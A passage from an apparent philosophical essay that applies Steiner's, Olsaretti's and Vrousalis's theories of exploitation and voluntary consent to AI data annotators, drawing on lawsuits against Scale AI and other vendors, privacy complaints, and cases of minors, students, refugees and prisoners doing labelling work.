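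Whether an annotator consents voluntarily also depends on her reasons for taking the job. Bornschein points out that, on Olsaretti's account, someone who knows she would starve without a job still takes it voluntarily if she would take it even with decent alternatives. An American annotator who would choose to work from home whatever else was on offer might be an example.

Anyone who uses this account has to decide what counts as an acceptable alternative. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* points out that average opinion in a poor African country might accept a tiny fraction of the income that people in a rich Western one consider the minimum. If the standard followed local opinion, an income too low to be an acceptable alternative for an American could be acceptable for a Kenyan, and her choice of a $2 job would count as more voluntary because her neighbours were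 poor. Tying the standard to food and shelter avoids most of this problem, but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough.

For Colburn, an option is unacceptable only if it is bad enough in itself that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to bear the loss, so a tempting offer can't make a decent job unacceptable by comparison. The geophysicist who leaves a good post for $90 an hour goes voluntarily, even if staying would have been foolish. Colburn also counts harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own, which would include most annotators' children. But he excludes purely moral pressure. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning has no morally acceptable alternative to jumping in, yet it would be strange to say that he doesn't save the baby voluntarily.

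In *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, Olsaretti accepts that beliefs are important but thinks the moral character of the options can also affect whether a choice is voluntary. The disagreement would matter for an annotator who has enough to live on but takes the job because she thinks it would be wrong to leave her late father's debts unpaid.

One of Colburn's refinements has an odd result for platform work. He considers an alcoholic who gives up drinking because he would otherwise die young. Colburn suggests the alcoholic quits voluntarily, because we should look at the choice he faces now, and one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. Freelance annotators accept work task by task, and few would lose their homes by skipping one batch. On this reasoning, an annotator could accept every task voluntarily even though she would be destitute if she refused them all. It seems more sensible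 to ask whether her decision to rely on the platform is voluntary.

### Two annotators with the same contract

Suppose Amina and Joyce both sign up to rate chatbot replies for $2 an hour. Amina has enough savings to cover food and rent for a year. Joyce has no savings, her rent is due on Friday and she knows of no other work. Suppose also that the vendor would have paid each of them $4 if nobody had violated anyone's rights.

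On Steiner's account, both women consent to work for $2 an hour, and both are exploited at that wage. Amina's savings make no difference, because she does the same work for the same pay as the other woman and has lost the same amount to the same injustice.

On Olsaretti's account, Amina chooses voluntarily, because she could live on her savings while she looked for something better. Joyce probably doesn't, unless she would have wanted this job anyway. Real annotators are harder to classify. Many Egyptian respondents had another job, for instance, and we would need survey data on whether they could live on that job alone.

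If we use Olsaretti's account of voluntariness in Steiner's definition of exploitation, the vendor exploits Amina but not Joyce, because Joyce's side of the deal isn't voluntary. Only Amina can complain of exploitation, even though Joyce is poorer and has less power to refuse. If Joyce saved a year's rent and kept working on the same terms, the vendor would begin to exploit her.

A defender of this combination could say that Joyce's complaint is more serious, like a forced labourer's. But the vendor didn't make her poor, its offer is the best she has, and she might be worse off if a court treated her agreement as worthless. Bornschein makes this objection to libertarians who adopt Olsaretti's account and also believe that only voluntary promises bind. They would have to treat the contracts of the very poor as unenforceable, including contracts between two poor people, and this would make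 it harder for anyone to lend to or trade with them.

The damage would be smaller for workers who can leave whenever they like. Bornschein notes that an employee who can quit at any time has no continuing obligation to work, while the employer must still pay for work done. Most platform annotators are in this position, but their confidentiality agreements still bind them after they leave. A court that followed Olsaretti might hold Amina to her agreement and release Joyce from hers, although both had clicked to accept the same terms.

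Olsaretti denies that her view condemns every offer to a desperate person. In a passage Bornschein quotes, she says a guide who knows the way out of a desert does no injustice by letting a lost traveller follow him, even though the traveller has no real choice. It would be unjust to let her follow only if she signed a contract to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages, because he would then be intentionally and avoidably contributing to her being forced. A vendor that could easily pay $4 but offers Joyce $2 because it knows she can't refuse seems to be doing the same. Bornschein objects that the traveller is forced because she is lost, which isn't the guide's doing. Being lost does explain why she needs a guide, but she has to work for ten years because the guide demands it.

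If Joyce's consent is valid despite her need, her contract can still count as exploitation under Steiner's test, but her poverty affects the verdict only if an earlier injustice caused it and it lowered her wage. If the vendor would have paid $2 even had no one's rights been violated, it exploits neither woman, even if its managers set that wage by working out how little someone in Joyce's position would accept. Many people would say those managers are clearly exploiters.

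Steiner therefore has to choose between excluding the poorest annotators and ignoring what makes their position so bad. Ignoring it seems the better choice for him, because excluding them would mean that Joyce loses a complaint by becoming poorer. If he ignores it, Joyce keeps whatever claim the injustice gives her, and a critic can still condemn the vendor's treatment of her on other grounds.

### Vrousalis on power over the vulnerable

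Some philosophers avoid the choice by dropping consent from the definition. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), the Marxist philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as using someone's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to gain at her expense. He thinks force is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploitation. A welfare state forces healthy taxpayers to support people too ill to work, but nobody thinks the ill exploit them.

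Vrousalis argues that people can be exploited without being forced. He imagines two landowners whose plots each yield a decent living without any work. One plot would be far more productive if someone worked it. Its owner offers to work for two hours and give the product to his neighbour, if the neighbour works for twelve hours on the better land and keeps only a little of what he produces there. The neighbour accepts and ends up slightly better off, while the owner gains a great deal. Nothing forced the neighbour to agree, but Vrousalis says the owner exploits him. On this view, neither Amina's savings nor a guaranteed income would protect her from exploitation.

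Vrousalis distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. People stuck in a pit are at risk from mudslides whatever anyone else does. If somebody above them has a rope and could easily throw it down, they also depend on his willingness to do so, which gives him power over them. Joyce is in a similar position if she needs money that she can get only from the vendor, and the vendor is free to withhold it. The platforms' habit of suspending accounts without explanation makes this power easy to see.

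Joyce might, however, be able to move to another vendor, and then no single company would have this power over her. Vrousalis answers a similar objection with an example of three thugs, each too weak to overpower a man alone. One of them demands the man's money, gets it because the other two are standing there, and runs off without sharing it. He dominates the man by using a power that only the group has. Vrousalis argues that an individual capitalist can likewise dominate a worker who could leave him only for another capitalist. The comparison is weaker for vendors that bid against one another for annotators, since thugs who competed to offer the man better terms would be less of a threat to him. Vrousalis grants that his argument requires the dominators to have common interests and some means of enforcing them, such as the state.

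In his later book *Exploitation as Domination*, Vrousalis (2022) calls exploitation a "dividend of servitude". He objects to one party serving the other, even where the price is fair and both sides gain.

Vrousalis therefore disagrees with Steiner about whether exploitation requires a past wrong. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* lists Steiner among the philosophers who think exploitation is wrong because of an unfair distribution. Vrousalis argues against such views with the example of a rescuer who finds a man in a pit and could easily get him out, but will do so only for a million euros or the man's signature on a sweatshop contract. The man may have started life with a fair share and turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Even if nobody had wronged him before, Vrousalis thinks this is as clear a case of exploitation as any.

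Vrousalis's survey *Exploitation* (2017) makes a similar argument directly against Steiner. In one example, taken from the philosopher Richard Arneson, Grasshopper idles all summer and has no food by January, while Ant has worked and stored food. Without a deal, Grasshopper would have a welfare level of two, which is misery, and Ant would have three. After Ant sells him food at a very high price, Grasshopper has three and Ant has twelve. Vrousalis says that Ant exploits Grasshopper even if Grasshopper has forfeited any right to better terms.

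Vrousalis says that, on Steiner's view, the exploiter benefits by violating the exploited person's rights. This description is too narrow, because the buyer in Steiner's example of the thief violates nobody's rights. But even with the description corrected, the Ant and Grasshopper and pit examples still count against Steiner's view, because nobody violates a right during the summer in the first or in the events that put someone in the pit in the second.

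Steiner and Vrousalis debated the question at the London School of Economics on 20 February 2014. LSE (2014) released a podcast of the event, and Pearson (2014) reported on it for the magazine Spiked in *An impoverished discussion about exploitation*, which was hostile to both speakers. Vrousalis said it didn't matter whether people had become vulnerable through their own actions or someone else's, because taking advantage of them was "despicable" either way. Steiner replied that the causes did matter. By Pearson's account, he said people are exploited whenever they get less from a mutual exchange than they would have got "in a completely just world".

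Pearson complained that this definition was far too broad. It may well cover a large share of the world's wages, but Vrousalis's definition covers at least as large a share. He holds that capitalism is exploitative by nature, and in his 2013 article even a very rich capitalist can exploit a merely rich one. The geophysicist on $90 an hour would therefore be exploited along with Joyce, though the geophysicist's case would be less urgent. His survey points to a narrower view, on which a low price is exploitative only if it leaves the worker at the buyer's mercy. On that view the geophysicist might not be exploited, and perhaps neither would Amina, but it is harder to explain why the landowner's comfortable neighbour would be.

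Steiner's best reply to the pit example is that the rescuer is callous and greedy, and that people can be both without committing an injustice. To show that the rescuer also acts unjustly, Vrousalis has to appeal to what human beings need to flourish and to which uses of power are disrespectful, and Steiner's liberal expects people to disagree about both. Steiner can also express the wrong in money, at least in principle, by saying that Joyce should have had $4 and got $2. Vrousalis (2019) measures servitude in labour time, which shows how much work Joyce has done without getting work in return, but not what wage would correct the wrong. Paying her $4 might leave her just as dependent on the vendor.

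Vrousalis can use this last point against Steiner. If Joyce's pay doubled but the vendor could still cut her off on Thursday with her rent due on Friday, she would still have a complaint, and Steiner's theory has no term for it. She could also tell whether she had a complaint by looking at how the vendor treated her, without reconstructing decades of history.

Ferguson, in his 2013 doctoral thesis, tries to keep something from each side. He starts from the ordinary idea that exploiters take unfair advantage of people, and argues that Steiner explains the unfairness well but sets too low a bar for taking advantage. The buyer who pays $90 in Steiner's example can be an exploiter without ever having heard of the theft. Vrousalis doesn't require knowledge either. He thinks that someone who buys a poor man's coat cheaply, believing the man to be an eccentric millionaire, exploits him unknowingly.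 A vendor that set one worldwide rate by computer, and knew nothing about Joyce or her rent, could therefore exploit her on either Steiner's or Vrousalis's account.

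## Annotators who are misled, unpaid, under age or compelled

Joyce knew what the job was and what it paid, and the vendor paid her. On Steiner's account, lies and threats can cancel consent, though poverty doesn't. Real annotators have complained that vendors hid what the work involved, cut their pay after they had started or withheld money they had earned. Some annotators are children, and others are students whose schools sent them to do the work.

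An annotator who hands over her work and gets nothing falls outside the table's row for exploitation, and her case resembles theft. An annotator who gets something but never agreed to the deal she is actually in also falls outside that row. Her case is like that of the woman who labels images at gunpoint, for whom the table has no row. The vendor exploits neither annotator in Steiner's sense.

Exploiting an annotator is usually not as bad as withholding pay she has earned. An exploited annotator is still better off than she would be without the job, but one whose vendor keeps her pay may be worse off than if she had never opened an account. A vendor that withholds earned pay has also violated her rights itself, while an exploiter may have violated nobody's. Exploitation can still cost an annotator more, since a vendor might keep $5 from one annotator and underpay another by hundreds of dollars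 over a year without breaking any promise.

### Hidden content and hidden clients

In January 2025, freelance annotators sued Scale AI, the vendor that owns Outlier and Remotasks, in federal court in California over disturbing tasks. Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability* summarises their complaint, Schuster v. Scale AI. The annotators allege that they had to feed AI models material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence, and that some spent hours conversing with a model on such subjects. They say they received too little warning and support, and developed depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* that Scale disputed the claims.

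Former Sama annotators who had worked on the OpenAI contracts made a similar complaint in a July 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament. They said that their contracts had not properly described the work.

The Schuster plaintiffs are suing for negligence, so they don't have to prove that anyone lied to them. Steiner's test depends more on what they knew when they accepted the tasks. Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography, and that this and a second job writing sexual messages to strangers left him with insomnia and post-traumatic stress. He accepted both jobs voluntarily if he knew what they involved, though his illness may still be a good reason to condemn them. But he didn't agree to look at any material that an employer hid from him when he took the job.

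Vendors more often stay silent about the work than lie about it. A liberal of Steiner's kind can arguably object to this silence when the material is likely to make an annotator ill, even though traders often withhold information without violating anyone's rights. Steiner, like most libertarians, thinks that people own themselves, so a vendor needs an annotator's permission before giving her such material, and she can't give permission for a risk nobody has mentioned. A drug company needs a volunteer's permission for the same reason before giving her a pill that may damage her liver. This argument covers only material that the vendor could expect to do harm, so it wouldn't cover work that is just unexpectedly dull, such as a week of labelling receipts.

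The argument doesn't extend easily to vendors who withhold the client's name. Posada's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* reports Venezuelan annotators saying that platforms seldom explained what their labels were for. Some had to outline objects in photographs of people's homes, apparently taken from floor level. One annotator said that naked people appeared in them many times. When annotators on the platform's forum wondered whether the householders had agreed to this, a moderator told them to stop discussing the project in public. The householders may well have had a complaint, but the annotators' own complaint is weaker, because someone who takes the job knowing that the vendor won't name the client has agreed to work for a client she can't identify. She would have a better case if the vendor had told her the labels were for a hospital when they were for an arms manufacturer.

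Disclosure can also be blunt. When annotators asked one platform what to do about illegal requests, its answer began "Drop your morals at the door". The platform warned them to expect pornography and pirated files, and said they could release any task that made them truly uncomfortable. Few people would like the tone, but an annotator who had read this and could skip a task without penalty did consent to the tasks she kept.

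### Whether a lie cancels the whole contract

Suppose a vendor tells Grace that she will label product reviews for $4 an hour. She works 180 hours in her first month, and for 30 of them the vendor has her label descriptions of child abuse instead. She clearly didn't agree to that work. It is harder to say whether she agreed to the other 150 hours, when she did the work the vendor had described.

In 2013, the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that a person who hides a deal-breaker from a sexual partner doesn't have the partner's valid consent. A deal-breaker is a fact that would have made the partner refuse. On this approach, whether Grace's consent was valid depends on what she would have done if the vendor had told her the truth.

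If she had known about the abusive texts, she might have turned down the job. In that case the vendor got all 180 hours through the lie, and she validly consented to none of them. Or she might have taken the job on condition that she could skip the abusive texts, in which case her consent to the other 150 hours is valid. She might also have agreed to label everything, but at $7 an hour for the abusive texts. Then she was willing to do all the work, and the lie cost her $3 an hour for 30 hours, or $90.

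It seems better to call Grace's case fraud, and to keep "exploitation" for people who know the terms they are accepting. The $90 does look much like the surplus in Steiner's account of exploitation, because Grace was willing to work and a rights violation explains why her pay was too low. But she didn't know what she was selling, whereas the seller in Steiner's robbery example knows what he is selling and what he will get for it, and the theft affects only how much other people can offer.

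By this test, two annotators could hear the same lie and do the same work, yet only one would have consented, because only she would have taken the job had she known the truth. The vendor treated them identically, and we can still blame it equally for lying to both, but it took work without consent only from the one who would have refused. A court would also struggle to find out what each would have done, since an annotator claiming damages has a reason to say she would have refused.

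Grace's behaviour after she learns the truth is better evidence. In English and American law, a lie about the terms usually makes a contract voidable, meaning the deceived person can cancel it or confirm it by carrying on once they know the truth. If Grace reads the abusive texts for a month, gets an honest description of the job and signs up for another month, it is natural to say she consents to the second month. Signing up again doesn't mean she agrees to the first, unless she chooses to forgive the vendor for it.

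The second month may not be voluntary either, depending on why she stays. If the vendor owes her two weeks' pay and would keep it if she left, she is staying under a threat to take what belongs to her, which makes her choice involuntary by Steiner's standards.

Suppose instead that the vendor has paid her in full, but she gave up a job in a shop to take this one, and the shop has since replaced her. Her second month is voluntary, because she now knows the truth and nobody is threatening her. She stays at $4 because she has nowhere else to go, but she would have held out for $7 if she still had the shop job. Her pay is too low because the vendor's lie led her to give up that job. This fits Steiner's definition of exploitation, with the vendor as both the buyer and the rights violator. A contract can therefore begin as fraud and become exploitation once the annotator knows the truth.

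### Pay withheld, refused or changed

One of Posada's interviewees, Juan, earned less than $10 a week when he started labelling images and about $40 once he had practised. Then the platform banned him and refused to pay him two weeks' wages, about $80 at his usual rate. He never learned why, and he had nobody to ask. AlgorithmWatch reports a similar case at Outlier, which suspended an annotator in India while he was waiting for his pay, and paid him nothing. The company didn't answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

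Both cases look like theft, since the men had done the work and were owed the money. A platform might answer that its terms let it keep the pay of anyone who cheats, for example by sharing an account. If Juan had agreed to such a rule and broken it, he would have forfeited the money. But a platform that won't say which rule he broke gives no reason to believe he broke one.

When a client rejects finished work, how the case is classified depends partly on what the client does with the labels. If an annotator agreed to be paid only for accurate labels, and hers are wrong and the client discards them, she has lost a fair bet. If the client refuses to pay but trains a model on them anyway, it has taken her work for nothing. Annotators can rarely tell which has happened, because they never see the client's training data.

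Changes to the terms cause more disagreement. Steve McKinney, a former annotator for Scale, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint alleges that Scale recruited people by promising $25 to $40 an hour, and that an algorithm then reduced or refused their pay when a project ran past its time limit. King & Siegel add his claim that Scale moved annotators to lower-paying projects without notice.

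When a vendor lowers its rate for tasks an annotator hasn't started, it is making a new offer that she can turn down, but when it lowers the rate for tasks she has finished, it is keeping money it owes her. The case is harder when the rate changes during a task. Suppose a task takes an hour and pays $30, and after 50 minutes the vendor cuts the price to $15. The annotator will probably continue, because she gets $15 for ten more minutes of work and nothing if she stops. The vendor had already agreed to pay $30 for the task, so it is threatening to withhold the whole sum unless she gives up half, even though her decision to continue looks like a free choice to work at the new rate.

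Time limits that the annotator knows about from the start are different, because she has accepted the risk of being slow. The quoted hourly rate can still mislead her if the vendor knows that hardly anyone finishes in time. More than half of the American annotators whose tasks came with estimated times told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. They may misjudge their own speed, but a vendor could check its records of how long tasks take.

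### Ten hours worked, six paid

A former annotator named Rogowicz brought another suit against Scale in January 2025. She said she typically worked about ten hours a day and got paid for five, partly because Scale didn't pay for training or for reading instructions. Her case raises the question of how to classify a contract when the vendor pays for only some of the work.

Suppose a vendor promises an annotator $5 for every hour she works. She works ten hours, but the vendor pays her for only six, a total of $30. Suppose also that it would have paid $7 an hour if nobody's rights had ever been violated.

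The vendor owes her $20 for the other four hours. She did not offer to work them for nothing, so the vendor has taken four hours of work against her will, which would count as theft in Steiner's table. She agreed to the $5 rate for the six paid hours, so that exchange was voluntary and each side gave the other something. She would have preferred $7, and by assumption the vendor would still have hired her at that price. The six paid hours of the same contract are therefore exploitation, with a surplus of $2 an hour, or $12 in all.

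The annotator earns $30 for ten hours, or $3 an hour, but that average combines two wrongs that need different remedies. The vendor exploits her by paying only $5 an hour, and steals from her by paying for only six of the ten hours. Paying for all ten hours at $5 would end the theft but not the exploitation. If the vendor raised the rate to $7 but still paid for only six hours, she would get $42, and the vendor would still be stealing four hours from her each day.

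Suppose instead that, before she starts, the vendor tells her that it pays only for completed tasks, that a day's work includes about four hours of reading and waiting, and that she can expect $30. She agrees. She works the same hours for the same money, but the vendor has kept its promise and stolen nothing. She has sold the whole day for $30, so whether she is exploited now depends only on whether a rights violation kept that price down.

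Real contracts often fall between these versions. For example, a recruitment advertisement may give an hourly rate, while the rule that waiting is unpaid appears in a long page of conditions. An annotator who never read the conditions may feel cheated in her first week, and the vendor may have taken the four unpaid hours from her. By her twentieth week she knows how many hours go unpaid, and if she keeps logging in, she is agreeing to sell those hours as part of a day's work for $30.

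### The wage suits

Most of the lawsuits also claim that vendors treat annotators as freelancers when they are legally employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime, breaks and reimbursement of expenses. To rebut this, the company must prove all three of these conditions: that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business of her own. Vendors have particular trouble proving the second, because they sell labelled data and annotators label it.

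Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's suit but denied liability. According to King & Siegel, a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The money is for people who worked for Scale, or through two associated firms, while living in California at any time between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

Chloe Agape, who worked for Scale from New York City, sued the company in May 2025. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports her allegation that Scale's software counted her time at the computer but left out meetings and phone calls. Scale said its teams worked hard to pay people fairly and that it would "vigorously defend" itself against inaccurate claims. On the day she filed, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale and two other firms that had been running since at least August 2024.

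Other vendors face similar claims. The annotators who sued Surge AI in May 2025 say that it deliberately misclassified them and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which brought this case and McKinney's, describes unpaid training and annotators who could not challenge an automated decision about their pay. In *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, Koo (2026) reports on a 2026 suit concerning more than 30,000 people. It accuses a start-up that supplies annotators to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of avoiding payroll taxes and benefits.

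Even if every allegation is true, it is unclear how Steiner would classify the unpaid money. A vendor that promises $25 an hour and pays less breaks an agreement, and any libertarian would say it owes the difference. But the law grants overtime pay and the minimum wage regardless of what the parties agreed. A strict libertarian thinks adults may sell their labour at any price, and would not accept that an annotator owns overtime pay she never bargained for. On that view, a vendor that wrongly calls her a freelancer breaks the law without stealing from her. Someone who thinks a democratic state can create property rights would say the vendor stole her overtime pay.

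However that dispute is settled, a vendor wrongs an annotator if it lies to her about what she would be giving up. It does this if it tells her that she is a freelancer with no claim to overtime and knows this is false. Even a strict libertarian can object to a lie that she relied on when she accepted the price. The Surge plaintiffs allege deliberate misclassification, which would support this argument, but a vendor that honestly misread the law would not have deceived anyone.

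### Personal data as a condition of pay

On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The group accuses Scale of tracking annotators and making them pass biometric checks before they can earn money. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000, though the complaints concern only European data protection law.

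EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a recording of one Dutch annotator's network traffic in May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that one of these tools, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and what the annotator typed. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It also said that contributors themselves switch on a separate tool that records their screens. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reviewed the complaints on 3 November.

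Scale's defence depends on consent, and European law sets a higher standard for consent than Steiner does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people must give consent freely, and they haven't if they can't refuse without suffering for it. If an annotator must submit a selfie or lose her income, her consent could fail that standard. On Steiner's account, a vendor that says at the start "no selfie, no job" is making her an offer, and her consent is valid if she accepts.

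This can change if a check comes after the annotator has earned money. Scale's privacy policy allows it to repeat the identity checks periodically. If it owed an annotator $200 and would not release the money until she sat for another recording, it would be demanding her data in return for her own money. She could reasonably call that a threat, unless the contract had warned her about such checks. Checks can also fail through no fault of the annotator. Posada describes Roberto, a Black annotator whose face a platform's recognition system could not verify. He asked for help on the platform's Discord server, and the moderators removed him.

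The trackers are harder to classify. If Scale told annotators about them, the annotators agreed to hand over the data. If it didn't, Scale took the data without asking, although philosophers disagree about whether people own facts about themselves. An annotator does own her computer, and she lets Outlier's website run on it to see her tasks. A hidden program that recorded her typing would go beyond that permission, whoever owns the recording.

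Any data an annotator knowingly hands over also affects the comparison of values in Steiner's test, because the vendor gets both her work and her data for the same wage. She can also suffer a loss if that data is exposed. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, reports that workers are suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal information. An annotator's agreement to give Mercor her details does not cover their exposure.

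### Minors

Most published accounts of annotation by minors, students, refugees and prisoners date from 2019 to 2023, so some of the arrangements they describe may have changed or ended.

Labelling platforms generally require users to be at least 18. In November 2023 WIRED reported that a boy in Pakistan had started at 15 by registering with a relative's details. Three other people, in Pakistan and Kenya, said they had also joined platforms as minors. Such users are hard to count because the platforms' records list them as adults.

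Unlike Grace, who was misled, the boy misled the platform about his age. The platform may not have agreed to deal with him at all. But it got the labels it wanted, and it could hardly keep both the labels and the money once it found out.

Steiner's theory of rights makes the boy's own consent difficult to assess. For Steiner, to have a right is to be able to insist on or waive another person's duty. Small children can't make such choices, so critics have long objected that the theory gives them no rights. But a boy of 15 who finds a job, gets around an age check and arranges to be paid seems quite capable of making them. If we accept his consent, his case goes in the same row as an adult's. If we don't, he handed over work without valid consent and got something back, a case the table doesn't cover.

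The law in many countries lets a minor cancel most contracts but holds the adult to them, so the boy could leave at any time and the platform would still have to pay him. This protects him better than treating his agreement as worthless, which would give the platform an excuse not to pay.

### Students, refugees and prisoners

Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational schools in China were supplying annotation companies with students who needed an internship to graduate. Chinese rules require such internships to fit the student's course. Labelling may fit a computing course, but it is hard to believe that it fits a nursing course.

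Whether such a student consents depends on what the school promised her. If the course had always included a placement in annotation and she enrolled knowing this, the placement is a condition she accepted, like an examination. If the school announced the placement in her final year, it is threatening to withhold a diploma that she has otherwise earned. She is then working under a threat even if her supervisor at the annotation company is polite.

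The company might reply that it has threatened nobody. Steiner needs a rule that treats the thief in his $90 example, who merely removes a better buyer, differently from the school. The thief doesn't care whether the seller accepts $90, whereas the school makes its threat to get the student to do this work. It seems reasonable that a threat cancels consent whenever someone makes it to secure the deal, whether or not that person is the buyer. Under that rule, the student's work is compulsory even if the company pays her its full value.

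In 2021 Rest of World published Phil Jones's account of people labelling data online in Dadaab, a large refugee camp in Kenya. Kenya has long required refugees to have permission to leave the camps, and few have obtained work permits. These restrictions leave a woman in Dadaab with little other paid work, but nobody threatens her to make her label images. On Steiner's view she consents, so her contract can be exploitative if the state has no right to confine her and the confinement lowers her wage.

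Prisoners also have few other buyers for their work. The Verge reported in 2019 that just under 100 prisoners in Finland were labelling text for a start-up called Vainu. In 2023 WIRED found women in a prison in Hämeenlinna doing similar work for another start-up, Metroc, for €1.54 an hour. The Finnish prison service presented the work as preparation for digital jobs after release. If a prisoner can choose laundry or a course instead without losing anything she is entitled to, she accepts the labelling voluntarily.

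Her wage is very low because the state prevents her from working for anyone else. But if a court convicted her fairly and the sentence is just, the state violates no right by locking her up, and Steiner would have to say that a start-up paying €1.54 doesn't exploit her. Suppose the woman at the next computer is innocent. She does the same work at the same rate, but her imprisonment violates her rights and keeps her from every better-paid job outside. The start-up exploits her, even if it knows nothing about her case.

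## What an hour of annotation is worth

On Steiner's view, the innocent prisoner who labels text for €1.54 an hour should have earned more. To say how much more, Steiner needs a figure for what an hour of her work is worth, and he needs the same for every other annotator.

### Miller's objection and Steiner's answer

In Steiner's table, the exploited party gives 5X and gets 3X, but the table doesn't specify what X measures. In 1987 David Miller objected that if X is some standard value, Steiner contradicts the liberalism he starts from. Ferguson agrees that using such a value would contradict it, but denies that Steiner meant one.

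Two other readings of X don't work either. If X measures what each item is worth to the person who gets it or gives it up, then both sides gain, as they did in the sale of the old television, and nobody has given more than she got. If X is the best price on offer at the time, a sensible annotator's hour would always be worth exactly what she was paid, because she takes the best offer she has.

Steiner keeps the idea of the best offer but imagines it in different circumstances. In his post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he takes the value of an item to be the most that anyone would be "willing and able" to pay for it, and a robbery can change what people are able to pay. An hour of annotation is therefore worth the highest bid it would draw if nobody's rights had been violated. Steiner later applied this standard to market prices in general, in a project on the just price outlined in Forschungskolleg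 Humanwissenschaften's *Hillel Steiner*. The size of an exploitation is then

surplus = price without the violation − price paid.

Ferguson adds figures to an auction that Steiner described in 1987. A woman would accept $500 for her car. One bidder would pay up to $800 and a second up to $1,000, and bids rise in steps of $10. The second bidder discovers that someone has stolen his wallet and drops out, so the first gets the car for $600. Without the theft, the second bidder would have won at $810, the first bid his rival wouldn't match. The surplus is $810 − $600, or $210.

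The seller lost less than $400 because the robbed man, though willing to pay up to $1,000, only needed to beat the next bidder. The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose one vendor could afford $9 an hour and no other would pay more than $4. It can attract annotators by offering slightly more than $4. If a thief puts that vendor out of business and the annotators end up earning $3 elsewhere, each loses a little over $1 an hour, not $6.

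Imagining the market without a violation means giving people back what they lost, but Ferguson notes that Steiner takes everyone's actual preferences as given. An annotator who likes working from home still likes it in the imagined market, and a developer with no use for galaxy pictures still won't bid for them.

This answers Miller, because the measure depends only on what people would choose to pay. But it makes the value of an hour depend on a theory of rights. Two liberals who agree on every fact about a contract can value the work differently if only one of them thinks an earlier land deal was theft. The value is also hard to determine, since it depends on bids that nobody made. However, Steiner (2018) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that people can exploit others without intending to.

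### Profits and mark-ups

Critics of annotation pay often compare an annotator's wage with the developer's earnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fits this complaint. An hour's work brings an employer $10, the worker would do it for anything above $2, and the employer pays $3. Together they gain $8, of which the employer gets $7 and the worker $1. Critics could call the wage exploitative because the split is so uneven.

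In the encyclopedia's counterexample to measuring exploitation by each side's share of the gain, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If he values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9 per cent of the gain, yet nobody would say that he exploits the seller. Steiner's objection to the measure is more basic. He holds that a low wage is exploitative only if something unjust explains it, however much more the employer could afford.

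A developer can also exploit annotators even if it loses money on its model. If it got its labels cheaply because somebody had burned down the offices of a vendor that paid more, the annotators lost the same amount per hour however well the model sold.

Some philosophers would divide the gains by a more careful rule, under which each side first recovers its costs and then shares the rest in proportion to its contribution. Cassee (2021), in *Trade, Exploitation, and the Problem of Unequal Opportunity Costs*, shows that this rule can go wrong when one side has a better outside offer. In his example, two parties contribute equally to a project that yields eight units. Each could have made one unit alone, so each gets four. If one of them then receives another offer worth three units, turning it down counts as a cost, and the rule gives that party five units and the other three.

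A developer could use such a rule to justify cutting wages in Kenya once it had found cheaper labor elsewhere. Cassee concludes that a defender of the rule would have to compare the actual deal with an imagined one in which both sides had equally good alternatives. Steiner makes a similar comparison, but he removes only the inequalities that come from violating rights.

Critics also often target the vendor's mark-up. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and about $11 of that didn't reach the junior annotators. Not all of the $11 is surplus on Steiner's test, because Sama had other costs. Even the part that was profit would count only if a rival would have offered it to the annotators in higher pay had nobody's rights been violated.

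A mark-up can still be evidence of what a rival could have paid. Suppose a vendor sells an hour of labelling for $12.50, pays the annotator $1.50 and spends $7 on everything else. A second vendor with the same costs could pay the annotator up to $5.50 without making a loss. If arson kept the second vendor out, the annotator's surplus could be as much as $4 an hour. If no second vendor was ever interested, the surplus is zero and the first vendor has a very profitable contract.

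### The same task abroad, and a living wage

Annotators in the United States earned a median of $15 an hour in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, while many in Kenya earn around $2 or less. Readers may naturally take the difference to be the amount that Kenyan annotators lose.

John Locke's view of prices counts against this. According to the encyclopedia, he thought the just price of a thing was the market price where the merchant sells it. He imagined one ship carrying corn to Dunkirk, where there is almost a famine, and another to Ostend, where conditions are normal. The merchant may charge much more in Dunkirk, provided the buyers can afford it. If he didn't, speculators would buy his corn and resell it at the higher price, and he couldn't make up for his losses in bad markets. By the same reasoning, an hour of labelling can justly cost more in Chicago than in Nairobi.

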